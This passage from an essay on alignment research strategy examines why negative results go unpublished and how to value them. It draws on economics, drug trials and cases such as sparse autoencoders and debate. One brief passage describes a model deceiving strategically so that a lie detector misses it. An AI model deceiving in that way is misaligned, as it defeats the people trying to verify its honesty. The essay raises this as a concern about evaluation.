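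Others don't show up because the review is organised by agenda, and an agenda may span many papers and organisations. When one group gives up and another carries on, the agenda is still listed as active. Superalignment appears only under OpenAI, in a remark that it has no named successor. Sparse autoencoders have their own entry as a current approach, despite a year of disappointing comparisons with simple baselines. Arb Research links to critiques of agendas where it can find them, but says that technical critiques are rather rare and that its coverage of them is probably severely lacking.

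The editors also acknowledge that they spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and mostly captured work that was already clear enough to write a paper about. An idea that somebody tried for six months and dropped before publishing would never have entered the review, so it could not later appear in the Graveyard. They warn that leaving out a paper or a researcher is not strong evidence against either. Similarly, an idea's absence from the Graveyard is not strong evidence that nobody tried it and gave up. Researchers who want to know whether anyone has already tried an idea will still have to ask around, though the review can help them find the right people.

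## Why failures go undisclosed and what that costs

Asking around works only if the people who know about a failure are willing to talk about it. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2016) presents an economic model of why companies often keep failures to themselves. An earlier version, from 2013, contrasts two episodes in mathematics. Timothy Gowers invited anyone interested to work on an unsolved problem on his blog. Twenty-seven people posted more than 800 comments, including their failed ideas, and solved a more general version of the problem in 37 days. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in secret for eight years. When referees found a mistake in his proof, he refused to release the flawed version because somebody else might have finished it and taken the prize.

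Companies racing to develop the same drug are in Wiles's position, with far more money at stake.

### Why a firm hides a dead end

In the model, two firms can each work on one of two research lines. The risky line is worth more in expectation but may be a dead end, while the safe line is certain to succeed eventually, for a smaller prize. The first firm to finish a line takes the whole prize for it. Both firms start on the risky line, and their results arrive at random times. Each firm learns of the other's successes, because the winner has to patent or publish them, but can't see the other's dead ends or which line the other is working on.

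Suppose one firm finds that the risky line of research is a dead end and switches to the safe one. If it tells its rival, the rival will switch too, and the two will compete for the safe line's prize. If it says nothing, it can pursue the safe line alone until the rival also discovers the dead end.

If two firms are equally fast and don't mind waiting, a firm that discloses the dead end has a 1/2 chance of winning the safe prize. If it hides the dead end and its rival stays on the risky line until getting a result, its chance rises to 3/4. This is because it has a 1/2 chance of finishing the safe line before its rival finds the dead end, and otherwise the race becomes even and it wins half the time.

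A firm gains by hiding a failure from its rival whenever the prize for the safe line of research is worth more than it costs to win, however small the difference. If the safe line is worth nothing, the firm loses nothing by disclosing the failure.

### Repeated dead ends and good lines abandoned

Secrecy causes two kinds of loss. A firm may keep working on a line of research that its rival already knows is a dead end. Or it may hear nothing from its rival for a long time, suspect that the rival has found a dead end, and abandon a line of research that is good.

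Akcigit and Liu used rough industry figures to estimate both losses for a race between two firms to develop a drug. The risky line of research has a 17% chance of producing a drug worth $1.4 billion, and the safe line leads to a drug worth $87 million. The faster firm gets a result every 15 months on average, and the slower one every 38 months.

| | Firms hide dead ends | Firms share dead ends |
|---|---|---|
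| Average time the slower firm spends on a risky line | 16.1 months | 10.9 months |
| Average time the faster firm spends on a risky line | 13.8 months | 10.9 months |
| Both firms' combined time on risky lines per successful drug | 14.9 years | 11 years |
| Spending per successful risky drug | $499 million | $382 million |

If the slower firm sees no result from either firm, it gives up on the risky line after 36 months. By then it should put the chance that the line is good at about 6%. The faster firm never gives up this way, because a slow rival's silence is weaker evidence.

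Akcigit and Liu then cut the safe line's value to $1 more than the cost of winning it. Secrecy still cost $19.3 million, or 12% of what the firms could have earned together. The firm that hides the dead end gains less than a dollar, while its rival may spend millions repeating the work.

Nearly all of that loss came from repeated dead ends. Early switching cost only about $24,000, but that counts just the firms' profits. Based on the figures in the table, it also delays the risky drug by almost four years, which would matter a great deal to patients.

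Switching too early can also lose more than switching too late. In the earlier example of 100 researcher-years, a year spent on Agenda A loses 2 units if A is infeasible, while a year spent on the fallback loses 8 if A is feasible. A field with those payoffs should worry a lot about people leaving a good agenda because they have heard nothing about it.

### What to conclude from silence

Suppose somebody gives a probability *m* to the claim that a research line is good, and a rival is working on it. If the line is good, the rival's success would become public at a rate of *r* per year, so the chance of hearing nothing for *t* years is exp(−*rt*). If the line is a dead end, there will never be a success to hear about, and the chance of hearing nothing is 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the line is good after *t* years of silence is

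m·exp(−rt) / (m·exp(−rt) + 1 − m)

If *m* is 0.5 and a success would appear once every two years on average (*r* = 0.5), three years of silence lower the probability from 50% to about 18%.

This calculation assumes that the rival really started on the line, that it would stay there until it succeeded, and that it would publish a success. Outsiders often don't know any of these things about an alignment group. A group might leave a good line because it lost its funding or its lead researcher. If groups leave for such reasons at a rate of *q* per year, the chance of silence on a good line becomes

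exp(−(r+q)t) + (q/(r+q))·(1 − exp(−(r+q)t))

The first term is the chance that the group is still working and hasn't yet succeeded. The second is the chance that it left before it could succeed. The table shows the probability that the line is good, starting from 50% and with *r* still at 0.5.

| Years of silence | Group never leaves for other reasons | Leaves at a rate of 0.1 a year | Leaves at a rate of 0.5 a year |
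|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 38% | 41% |
| 3 | 18% | 23% | 34% |
| 5 | 8% | 17% | 33% |
| 10 | 1% | 14% | 33% |

In the last column, the probability never falls below a third, however long the silence lasts, because half of all groups on a good line leave before they succeed. Somebody who would give up at 20% should leave within three years in the first column and within five in the second, but should never leave in the last column because of silence alone.

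When a team's breakup is public, outsiders know when to stop treating its silence as evidence about its work. The Superalignment team broke up in May 2024, so its silence since then isn't evidence about its plan.

Silence is also weak evidence when a group might keep a success to itself. If a group would publish one success in five, three years of silence lower the probability of success only from 50% to 46%. MIRI, which kept most of its results private, may have been such a group. Before its 2020 announcement, outsiders had little reason to treat its silence as a sign of failure.

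Akcigit and Liu's own formula gives a smaller update than the simple one even when the rival never leaves for unrelated reasons:

m / (1 + (1 − m)rt)

For the same figures, this is about 29%. In their model, a rival that had found a dead end would have moved to the safe line and might have had a public success there by now. Complete silence is therefore some evidence that the rival hasn't found a dead end. If the rival announces a success on the safe line early in the race, the other firm can conclude that the risky line is a dead end.

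In the example of 100 researcher-years, Agenda A starts with a 30% probability of being feasible, and the field should leave once that drops below 20%. With *r* at 0.5, the probability given by the simple formula falls to 20% after about 13 months of silence. But even if A is feasible, there is a 58% chance of hearing nothing for that long, so a field that followed this rule would usually abandon a feasible agenda.

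Disclosing failures reduces this problem. Suppose success on a good line of research becomes public at a rate of *s* per year, and failure on a dead end at a rate of *f* per year. After *t* years of silence, the odds that the line is good are the original odds multiplied by exp((*f* − *s*)*t*). If failures and successes become public equally fast, silence is no evidence either way. If failures come out faster, silence is evidence that the line is good. With *f* at 0.5 and *s* at 0.2, three years of silence would raise the probability from 50% to 71%.

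### What drug firms do when a rival fails

Failures in clinical trials are unusually hard to hide. Drug companies have to register their trials publicly, and they usually disclose stopped projects in press releases, financial filings or updated lists of drugs in development. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) used these records to test whether companies learn from each other's failures.

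Krieger followed 10,639 projects, each testing one drug for one disease, in phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works, and the US regulator eventually approves only about 16% of the drugs that reach it. Krieger compared projects in the six months after news of a rival's failure with projects of similar age, for the same disease, that had not had such news. He counted two drugs as the same technology if they acted on the same biological target in the same way.

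A rival's failure could make a company more or less likely to continue its own project. The failure removes a competitor, so the project would be worth more if it worked, but it may also show that the technology both companies use doesn't work.

| Rival project that failed | Change in the rate at which firms stopped their own project |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same technology | Up 109% |
| Different disease, same technology | Up 17% |
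| Same disease, different technology | No significant change |

For all failures of the same technology together, Krieger reports a 23% rise in the rate at which companies stopped projects, although the coefficient in his table corresponds to about 32%. Either way, companies treated the failure of a similar drug mainly as a warning. They stopped an average of 1.2% of projects each quarter, so even a 109% rise would bring the rate only to about 2.5%, and most companies carried on.

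When a company discloses a failure, its competitors can act on the warning. In 2018, Incyte announced that the cancer drug epacadostat had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of a drug that acted on the same enzyme, citing a competitor's failed trial as part of the reason. Bristol-Myers ended three trials of its own version, which it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

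Similar drugs might also fail at about the same time because they share a flaw, without any company learning from another. Krieger found that companies didn't stop projects more often in the months before the rival's announcement. His results also held when he looked only at young projects, most of which could not yet have finished their own trials. These checks make a shared flaw an unlikely explanation, though he had no experiment that assigned failures at random.

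He also found that companies in phase III, the last stage before approval, didn't respond to rivals' failures in phase II. They already had better evidence from their own trials. Similarly, an alignment team with strong results of its own should usually react less to another team's failure than a new team should.

Krieger then simulated what would have happened if companies had learned nothing from failures of the same technology. They would have stopped 129 fewer projects and kept trials going for an extra 1,683 project-quarters, or 3.7% more. From this he estimated that learning from competitors had redirected more than $2 billion in research spending.

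He calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It assumes companies would have started the same projects without disclosure, which is doubtful because his results suggest they test riskier drugs when they expect to learn from rivals. It also can't show whether companies were right to stop. Some of the $2 billion may have come from companies abandoning workable drugs because a similar one had failed. The study shows that public failures change what other people do, but the value of those changes depends on how many of the failures were false negatives.

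### Null results that stay in the drawer

Researchers also leave failures unpublished when they have no competitor to mislead. *Nothing's plenty*, a 2018 survey article on null results in physics education research, describes a widespread bias against publishing null results in the social sciences and medicine. This bias often arises because authors and journals pay too much attention to statistical significance.

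Chopra, Haaland and colleagues tested this attitude experimentally in *The Null Result Penalty* (2024). According to a summary from the University of Copenhagen (2023), about 500 economists from the world's top 200 economics departments each read descriptions of four hypothetical studies based on real ones. The researchers varied whether a study had found a significant effect or a null result, and kept other features the same, including sample size and the precision of the estimate.

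VoxEU's *Null result penalty* reports that economists thought a study was 14.1 percentage points less likely to be published if it had a null result, a fall from about 57% to 43%. They also rated its quality 37.3% of a standard deviation lower, although the method was the same. The penalty was about as large among journal editors as among PhD students, so experience doesn't seem to remove it.

The penalty for null results was larger when experts had predicted a large effect. If the purpose of publishing is to help people choose what to work on, the penalty should be smaller in those cases, because a well-run study should change more plans when its null result is unexpected. Similarly, alignment teams may find it harder to publish the failure of a popular method than that of an obscure one, even though more people need to know about it.

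These were opinions about imaginary papers, and real referees may behave differently. In another experiment, the organisers of a 2015 conference put a made-up abstract among the real submissions and showed reviewers either a significant or a non-significant result. Reviewers preferred the significant one, but the effect wasn't huge, according to Discover. Even a small preference can matter if researchers expect a larger one and don't write up their null results.

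### Paying for dead ends

Akcigit and Liu propose paying firms that disclose their failures. A firm can't easily sell information about a dead end directly. The buyer can't judge the information without seeing it, and once she has seen it, she has no reason to pay.

In their scheme, both firms deposit money with a mediator. The first firm to report a dead end receives a fixed payment from the other's deposit, and both then move to the safe line. The payment must be large enough that a firm would rather report at once than work on the safe line alone for a while. If the safe line is worth $10 million more than it costs to win, the slower firm must receive about $4.7 million to report and the faster one about $1.8 million. The slower firm needs more because its report brings a stronger competitor onto the safe line. The payments only move money between the firms, and the scheme would save them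 about $22 million in total.

Akcigit and Liu do not recommend this exact scheme, because the right payments depend on details that a real mediator wouldn't know. They also assume that a firm can prove it has found a dead end. If it couldn't, it might falsely report one, collect the payment and pursue a promising line of research without competition.

Proving that an approach is a dead end would be a serious problem in alignment too, even for honest groups. Soares couldn't tell whether MIRI's ideas or its execution had failed, and Ought couldn't separate a bad method from a bad choice of task. A fund that paid only for proven dead ends could not have paid either group. Paying for every reported failure would reward careless work, since a careless team can produce failures more quickly.

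*Rewarding Failure* (Guerra, Parisi and Sawicki) separates conclusive failures from inconclusive ones. In its model, exactly one of several research paths leads to success. If there are five equally likely paths and a firm proves that one is a dead end, everyone else's chance of picking the right path rises from 20% to 25%. If only two paths are left, the same proof raises it from 50% to 100%. Inconclusive failures have no value for others.

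That last assumption is too strict for alignment. Redwood's injury classifier didn't settle whether adversarial training can work, but in a follow-up Redwood still warned other teams not to ask contractors for borderline examples. Guerra and colleagues leave out wider lessons like this one to keep their model simple.

Guerra and colleagues also identify a drawback of disclosure. If everyone can use information about failures for free, each firm has a reason to wait for another to fail first. Trade secrets remove the reason to wait, but then firms repeat each other's dead ends. They consider subsidies for firms that publish their failures, and "negative patents", which would give the discoverer of a dead end a kind of property right in the finding.

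Alignment funders could adopt subsidies more easily than patents. For example, a funder could hold back part of a grant until the team had reported what it tried and why it stopped. Biology set a precedent with the 1996 Bermuda Principles, under which scientists who refused to share their human genome data online would receive no grant money. Tying the payment to the report instead of the failure would avoid rewarding bad work, and a team that honestly reported not knowing why its approach failed would still qualify. Holding back grant money would not affect research that a company pays for itself.

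### Registering a study before its results

Researchers can also commit to a plan before they know how a study will turn out. With preregistration, they publish the plan in advance, so others can see if the results never appear. With a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever it finds, so the null result penalty can't affect the decision.

*Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?*, a 2020 article, accepts that both practices lead to more reporting of null results but doubts that this is worth much. It argues that a null result is an absence of evidence, not evidence of no effect. On this view, publishing more null results mostly adds findings that researchers can safely ignore, though it may stop people from repeating uninformative tests.

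A null result is strong evidence against a method only if the test would probably have detected a working one. Suppose a method has a 30% chance of working, and the test gives a false positive 5% of the time when a method doesn't work. If the test would detect a working method 90% of the time, a null result lowers the probability that the method works to about 4%. If it would detect a working method only 20% of the time, a null result lowers the probability only to 27%. *Nothing's plenty* begins with the Michelson-Morley experiment, which is famous because it should have detected the Earth's motion through the ether and didn't.

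Registration could make null results better as well as more common, if reviewers used the plan to check that the test was strong enough. A reviewer might have noticed that Redwood's test set of ordinary stories was too small. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did something similar informally when it said in advance what would count as an encouraging result for sparse autoencoders.

Registration suits decisive experiments on methods that already exist. It would be much harder to use for research like MIRI's, where nobody could have specified in 2017 which experiments would settle the question. Even for experiments, a company that doesn't want to publish a failure can decline to register the study.

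### A journal that asks for negative results

In 2026, researchers announced the Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed journal for research on aligning AI. Christiano and Irving, two of the three researchers who proposed debate, are among its advisers. The journal began by inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

Its policy says that negative results are in scope and that "we would like more of them". It lists four kinds: proofs that something is impossible, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published results, and failed attempts to formalise an idea, if the researchers can state why the attempt failed. A paper of any of these kinds doesn't need to include a positive result.

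But the journal also wants claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. It plans to reject two kinds of paper without review: interpretability results that make no formal claim about what such findings can establish, and studies of attacks and defences that don't engage with theory.

| Negative result | Likely fit with the journal |
|---|---|
| Theorem that behaviour and simplicity don't reveal preferences | Good, as an impossibility result |
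| Obfuscated arguments in debate | Good, as a counterexample |
| Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines | Doubtful, unless the paper makes a claim that goes beyond the models tested |
| Redwood's injury classifier | Poor, because it was mainly an experiment in attack and defence |
| MIRI's 2017 programme | Poor, because MIRI could not say why it failed |
| Ought's factored cognition experiments | Doubtful, because the results depended heavily on the choice of task |

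The journal would therefore help most with theorems and counterexamples, which researchers already had good reasons to publish. It would do less for failed experiments and abandoned projects, which are more likely to go unpublished. The narrow scope may be justified, because it makes the journal easier to run well, but researchers will still need somewhere else to publish failed experiments.

The journal's other plans could make the negative results it does accept more useful. In April 2026, the Alignment Journal proposed publishing each accepted paper with a second abstract, in which a reviewer sets out the paper's strengths, weaknesses and caveats. The acceptance criteria also require authors to make serious caveats suitably prominent, for example by including them in their own abstract. Either rule might have prevented the problem with the abstract of Redwood's conference paper.

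The journal also plans to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper. This should make careful review of a failed proof more likely, but authors would receive nothing. A researcher who has given up on an idea would still have to spend weeks writing it up when she could be working on the next one.

### How alignment groups differ from drug firms

In Akcigit and Liu's model, firms hide dead ends because only one of them can win each prize. Many alignment researchers would be happy for somebody else to solve the problem, and a non-profit loses little by helping another group avoid a dead end. Alignment researchers should therefore behave more like the mathematicians on Gowers's blog than like drug companies. But they still compete for grants, staff and reputation, and a group that depends on donors may fear that admitting failure will reduce its funding.

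The commercial motive is stronger at AI companies. A company that finds a popular safety method doesn't work may gain if its competitors keep spending on it, as in the model. It may also worry that customers and regulators will ask whether its products rely on that method. Still, Google DeepMind published its disappointing results on sparse autoencoders, so competition doesn't always lead to secrecy.

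Some groups also share MIRI's worry that publishing a failed idea could help somebody build more powerful AI, whereas describing a drug that doesn't work is rarely dangerous. Payments and journals can't remove that risk, and full disclosure may be the wrong goal for such ideas.

Alignment lacks the public records that made Krieger's study possible. Drug companies register a trial before it starts, and trials of two drugs with the same target clearly test related ideas. Nobody has to register an alignment agenda, and outsiders may disagree about whether two agendas are similar enough for one's failure to count against the other. Success is also harder to recognise in alignment, which has no equivalent of regulatory approval for a drug, so the success rate in the formula for silence is partly a guess.

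In the drug model, hidden failures mainly waste research money, but in alignment they may also lead a developer to rely on a method that another group privately knows to be faulty, and to release a system it would otherwise have held back. Neither the losses Akcigit and Liu estimate nor Krieger's $2 billion includes this kind of harm. This risk gives AI companies a stronger reason to tell each other when a safety method in use fails than when an early idea does.

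For most other failures, a group could remove much of the guesswork by writing down when it started on an approach, when it stopped, and whether it stopped because of the results. This would take little time, and outsiders would then know whether to use the first or last column of the table on silence. After five years, the figure is 8% in one and 33% in the other.

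## Counting negative results in an estimate

A record of why each agenda stopped would help funders as well as researchers. Funders usually estimate how likely an agenda is to succeed and how much a success would be worth, and they count a failure as zero. Zero is often too low, but the cases so far differ too much for one figure to fit them all.

| Case | Kind of result | What it rules out | How the researchers announced it | Who relied on the approach | Documented redirection | Later revival |
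|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences from behaviour | Proof, plus a conjecture | Learning preferences from behaviour and simplicity alone | Paper | Probably few people | One group added assumptions | Work with added assumptions never stopped |
| Debate | Counterexample, later a lower bound | Cheap checking of long arguments that one error can overturn | Public report with examples | Researchers on debate and iterated amplification | Debate researchers designed new protocols | Work never stopped |
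| Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) | Experiments | The SAEs and tasks tested | Open post and papers | Much of interpretability | Google DeepMind's team moved to other topics | Other groups still work on SAEs |
| Redwood's classifier | Experiment | Little beyond this classifier | Overly positive announcement, then a correction | Mainly Redwood | Redwood preferred simpler tasks to a rerun | Not by Redwood |
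| MIRI's 2017 programme | Failure of unknown cause | Unclear, because the details are private | Brief statement | MIRI's staff and donors | MIRI's own staff | None known |
| No stated finding: Ought | Inconclusive experiments | Little beyond the tasks and designs tried | Published data, with a later explanation on a forum | Ought and researchers on iterated amplification | Ought moved to a product | Partly, in Elicit |
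| No stated finding: Superalignment | None about the plan as a whole | Nothing | Resignations | OpenAI | Staff moved to other teams and companies | Yes, at Anthropic |

The proof rules out more than any other result in the table but probably led few people to change direction, so a broader result doesn't necessarily influence more people. Other groups responded to the proof and to the debate counterexample mostly by repairing the approach rather than abandoning it. In the other five rows, the people known to have changed direction are those who had been doing the work. This may reflect gaps in the records as much as what happened in the field, since researchers who drop an idea rarely write down what persuaded them.

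Only MIRI's programme has no known successor, and few outsiders know enough about it to continue it. Because so many other approaches continue in some form, an estimate has to allow for the chance that people will abandon a workable one.

### From a failure to a number

The general formula for the value of information covers every possible outcome and choice. For a negative result, a shorter sum is enough:

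V = r · E · (p·g − q·ℓ)

Here *p* is the chance that the research reports a failure and the approach is infeasible, and *q* is the chance that it reports a failure and the approach is feasible. *E* is the effort at stake, in researcher-years, and the reach *r* is the share of that effort that moves. Each researcher-year that moves gains *g* if the approach is infeasible and loses ℓ if it is feasible.

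The imperfect test in the example of 100 researcher-years supplies all the figures.

1. **Chance of a conclusive failure.** The test reports failure 69% of the time. In 63% of all cases Agenda A is infeasible and the report is right, and in 6% it is a false negative.
2. **Effort still on the approach.** All 100 researcher-years lie ahead.
3. **Reach.** Assume for now that everyone moves.
4. **Advantage of the fallback.** It yields 2 units per researcher-year, and an infeasible A yields nothing, so the expected gain is 0.63 × 100 × 2 = 126.
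5. **How much sooner the result came.** Assume for now that nobody else would ever have found out, so all 100 researcher-years count.
6. **Cost of abandoning a workable approach.** A feasible A yields 10 units per researcher-year, 8 more than the fallback. The expected loss is 0.06 × 100 × 8 = 48.

The result is 126 − 48 = 78, as before. But not everyone will move, and the number who do depends partly on what the team publishes. The shares in the next table are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

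| What the team does after a failure | Share of effort that moves | Value of the research |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a full report | 90% | about 70 |
| Publishes a brief note | 40% | about 31 |
| Says nothing, and only its own people move | 10% | about 8 |

Without the test, the field's best plan was worth 300. The possibility of a negative result therefore adds about 3% to that value if the team would keep the result quiet and about 23% if it would publish in full. A funder who wants the larger gain should ask the team to publish a full report before agreeing to fund the research.

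A team that already knows it has failed should use the higher value of 113, the average value of the move given a negative test result. Writing a full report instead of a brief note moves another 50% of the effort, which is worth about 57 units. If the report took a whole researcher-year, the author would give up the 2 units they could have produced on the fallback. Few research tasks produce that much value for the time spent, but nearly all of the gain goes to other groups, while the author alone gives up the time.

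### If others would have found out anyway

Suppose the 100 researcher-years are ten people working for ten years, and another group would have run the same test three years later with the same outcome. The first group's result then changes what people do for only three years. It affects 30 researcher-years instead of 100, and its value falls from 78 to about 23.

The sum can be negative if the later evidence would have been better. Suppose that three years of work on A would have shown for certain whether it was feasible. If everybody leaves A after a negative result from the imperfect test, nobody will be left to find out. When A is infeasible, the field gains three years on the fallback, worth 0.63 × 30 × 2, or about 38. When A is feasible, the field loses ten years of work on A, worth an expected 48. It would do better to ignore the early result and keep working on A until the three years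 are up.

However, some researchers can stay while others leave. If nine people leave and one stays, and that person can still settle the question within three years, the early report is worth about 21. A false negative then leads to three years of reduced effort instead of ten years of none. This is one reason to want a reach slightly below 100%, at least when the evidence is uncertain and a small team can keep testing the approach.

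When Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that they were giving SAE research lower priority, they said they could imagine returning to it for a particularly important and tractable idea, or if somebody made significant progress on the main flaws. They already saw one hopeful sign in Matryoshka SAEs, a new design that reduced some of those flaws. Another reason to keep following SAE research is a response to the finding that simple baselines steer models better than SAEs. *Methodological disaster zone*, a page by an adviser to the researchers who reported that finding, mentions a response paper whose title claims the opposite.

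The amount of work that negative results on SAEs could have redirected is harder to estimate. Wiblin says mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, but nobody has counted how many of them worked on SAEs. Several groups also reported similar results at about the same time. If 100 people were working on SAEs and the other groups would have persuaded them three months later, the DeepMind result brought forward decisions about how to spend 25 researcher-years. Together, the groups' results might deserve credit for much more.

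Dividing the credit within such a group is awkward. In the earlier calculation about SAEs, only the third of three independent losses made a major advance unlikely enough that people should leave. If each result were credited only with the decisions it changed by itself, the third would get all the credit. It is fairer to value the three together and then divide the total.

### Findings that change nobody's mind

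The first two losses in that example raise the question of whether to publish a finding that doesn't change what people do. Economists have studied this question for journals. In the model in *Which Findings Should Be Published?* (Frankel and Kasy, 2022), a study matters only because it informs some choice. The model also includes a penalty for each published paper, which can represent the attention it draws away from other papers. If a journal rejects a study, readers never see it and carry on as before.

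Frankel and Kasy use "null result" in an unusual sense, to mean a finding that leaves the best choice unchanged. Publishing such a finding has a downside and no immediate benefit, so in the basic model the journal should reject it. A reported failure of Agenda A is not a null result in this sense, since the field should respond by moving to the fallback. A test that A passes is a null result, because the field was going to work on A anyway.

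When people choose along a scale, such as how much money to put into something, the journal should publish estimates far enough from what readers expected. The rule is

|X − μ₀| ≥ (1 + S²/σ₀²) · √c

where *X* is the estimate and *S* its standard error, μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of readers' prior, and *c* is the cost of publishing. If μ₀ is 0, σ₀ is 1 and *c* is 0.25, a study with a standard error of 0.5 is worth publishing when its estimate is at least 0.625 away from 0. With a standard error of 2 it would have to be at least 2.5 away, because readers should mostly ignore so noisy a study.

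A finding with no immediate benefit can still prevent a later mistake. Suppose readers start with a prior for a method's effect that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A study with a standard error of 0.5 then estimates the effect at exactly 0, so their best estimate stays the same. Later, a study with a standard error of 1 estimates the effect at 2. Readers who have seen only the later study should estimate the effect at 1, while those who have seen both should estimate it at about 0.33.

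Knowing about the earlier study reduces the expected squared error from 0.30 to 0.17, averaged over what the later study might find. If the earlier study's standard error were 2, the reduction would be only about 0.006, so almost all of the benefit comes from its precision. The benefit also nearly disappears if the later study is extremely precise, because readers will then reach an accurate estimate without the earlier one. The same happens if the later study is extremely noisy, because readers will barely change their estimates in response to it.

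In this extended model, the later study happens whatever the journal does. That may not hold in alignment, where a published failure can discourage researchers from running the next test.

Frankel and Kasy say that publishing everything would be best if doing so used no resources, and that selective publication misleads readers. For example, if a journal accepts only results that differ significantly from zero and the true effect is zero, the usual 95% confidence intervals it publishes will never contain the true effect. In the American Economic Association's *Publishing the most valuable findings* (2022), Frankel said the main message for reformers was to be careful if somebody has to decide where readers focus their attention. That applies to top economics journals, which accept fewer than 6% of submissions, but less to a public archive of failed projects that people search only when they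 are considering a similar one.

### When a null result is the surprising one

Researchers often assume that a statistically significant result tells them more than a non-significant one. Abadie (2020), in *Statistical Nonsignificance in Empirical Economics*, showed that the opposite is true whenever readers expected significance with a probability above 50%. The two posteriors, weighted by how likely each outcome was, must average to the prior, so the less likely outcome has to move beliefs further. The ratio is

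(shift after a non-significant result) / (shift after a significant result) = P(significant) / P(non-significant)

In Abadie's example, readers think an effect is probably near 1, with a standard deviation of 1, and researchers take ten measurements that each have a standard deviation of 1. Readers should see a 70% chance of a significant result, so a non-significant one moves their beliefs about 2.4 times as far as a significant one would. With 100 measurements, the chance rises to 91% and a non-significant result moves their beliefs about 9.5 times as far.

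Abadie's argument applies to readers who learn only whether a result was significant. If they also see the estimate and its standard error, being told whether it was significant adds nothing. Abadie also points out that economists rarely have reason to think an effect is exactly zero. Alignment researchers often do, because an infeasible approach may achieve nothing at all. In that case, a positive result can be the surprising one.

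In the example of Agenda A, the test result is a failure 69% of the time. A failure lowers the probability that A is feasible by 21 percentage points and a pass raises it by 47, a ratio of 31 to 69, as in Abadie's formula. Yet all 78 units of value come from the failure, because only a failure changes what the field should do.

### Planning to fail early

A team can find out sooner whether its approach is feasible by choosing which parts to work on first. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt writes that he used to do the easy parts of a project first, then discover a fundamental obstacle in the hard part and have to throw away most of his earlier work. His rule is to do whatever is most informative per unit of time. That isn't always the hardest part, which may be hard because it is slow rather than because it is likely to fail.

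If a part takes time *t* and succeeds with probability *s*, and a failure is equally likely to show up at any moment, failures arrive at the rate

λ = −ln(s) / t

and the team should start with the part that has the highest rate. Steinhardt compares a calculation that takes 12 hours and has a 90% chance of success with an unfamiliar task that takes 2 hours and has a 65% chance. The rates are about 0.009 and 0.215 per hour, so the unfamiliar task should come first by a wide margin.

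In another of his examples, which task to start with depends on when failures appear. An easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, while a hard one takes 4 hours and succeeds 40% of the time. If failures appear only at the end of a task, starting with the easy one saves 24 minutes on average and starting with the hard one saves 18. If failures can appear at any moment, the rates slightly favour starting with the hard one.

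The same reasoning applies to a research agenda, with researcher-years in place of hours. Suppose a team has to build a tool and test the assumption behind its agenda. Building the tool takes 12 researcher-years and has a 90% chance of working. Testing the assumption takes 2 researcher-years, and the assumption has a 65% chance of being true. The agenda has a 58.5% chance of success in either order, but the team expects to spend 13.8 researcher-years if it builds the tool first and 9.8 if it tests the assumption first.

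If the assumption is false, the team can announce this after one year instead of seven. If ten other people are relying on the same assumption, the extra six years of notice could redirect up to 60 researcher-years of their work, far more than the team itself saves.

Steinhardt would go further and look for a quick way to check each part before doing any of them properly. One way is to replace a difficult component with a version that has an unfair advantage, such as access to the answers. If the system still doesn't work, improving that component won't fix it. Another is to run a simulation where the researcher knows the truth. Korznikov and colleagues did something like this for SAEs in 2026, using artificial data with known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them. A test like that needs no large language model, so somebody could probably have run it years earlier.

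Google DeepMind's interpretability team now aims to limit its exploration of an idea to two weeks. It then looks for a practical task that would show whether the idea is right, and moves on if it can't find one. The team also warns that results on such a task can be misleading. A lie detector that catches only explicit statements like "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives strategically.

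An attempt can fail early without showing clearly that the plan behind it is wrong. Steinhardt points out that a plan with three connected steps and ten ways to do each has 1,000 versions, so one failed attempt is very little evidence against the plan. He therefore asks why the attempt failed and looks for a reason that would rule out many versions at once. He adds that losing motivation after a few disappointments doesn't rule out an idea.

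Steinhardt's evidence for the method is his own experience. He went from more than a year of little progress to finishing a project about every four months, though he acknowledges that other changes helped. The method suits some agendas better than others, because a team can put its tests in order only if it can say what they are. That would have been difficult for MIRI in 2017. A quick test saves time, but if it has a high rate of false negatives, it can drive people away from a good approach.

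### Objections to crediting failure

If funders give credit for failures, weak teams may claim that credit. Steinhardt, who has a related worry, is less keen than most people on publishing negative results unless the researchers understand what caused the failure.

The estimate already gives weak research very little. If a team would fail 90% of the time whether or not its approach was feasible, its failure provides no evidence about the approach and is worth nothing. Failing at something hopeless is also worth nothing if nobody was working on it, because no effort was at stake. A careful failure can be worth more. In one case, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes how researchers who tested SAE probes on 113 datasets were discouraged because they had wanted SAEs to win, but came to see a rigorous negative result as an important contribution.

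The objection still has some force in practice. The estimate depends on the rate of false negatives, and the team that failed is usually best placed to judge that rate but also has the most reason to understate it. Funders would be wise to get the rate from someone else, preferably before the research begins.

Hindsight can also give a negative result too much credit. Someone who knows that an approach failed may forget that it could have succeeded, and may credit the result with every change that followed. A funder who compared proposals using the 113 units that a reported failure is worth, instead of the 78 expected beforehand, would overstate the value of the research by about 45%. Forgetting that another group would have run the same test three years later is a worse mistake, because it more than triples the estimate, from 23 to 78.

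Writing down the inputs in advance prevents most of this. A funder can record the probability of success, the number of people on the approach and how soon others are likely to test it, then use those figures whatever the result. The record also protects researchers from the opposite error of saying afterwards that everybody knew the approach would fail. Smith and colleagues, for example, said they were surprised that SAEs did worse than linear probes and that the probes did so well.

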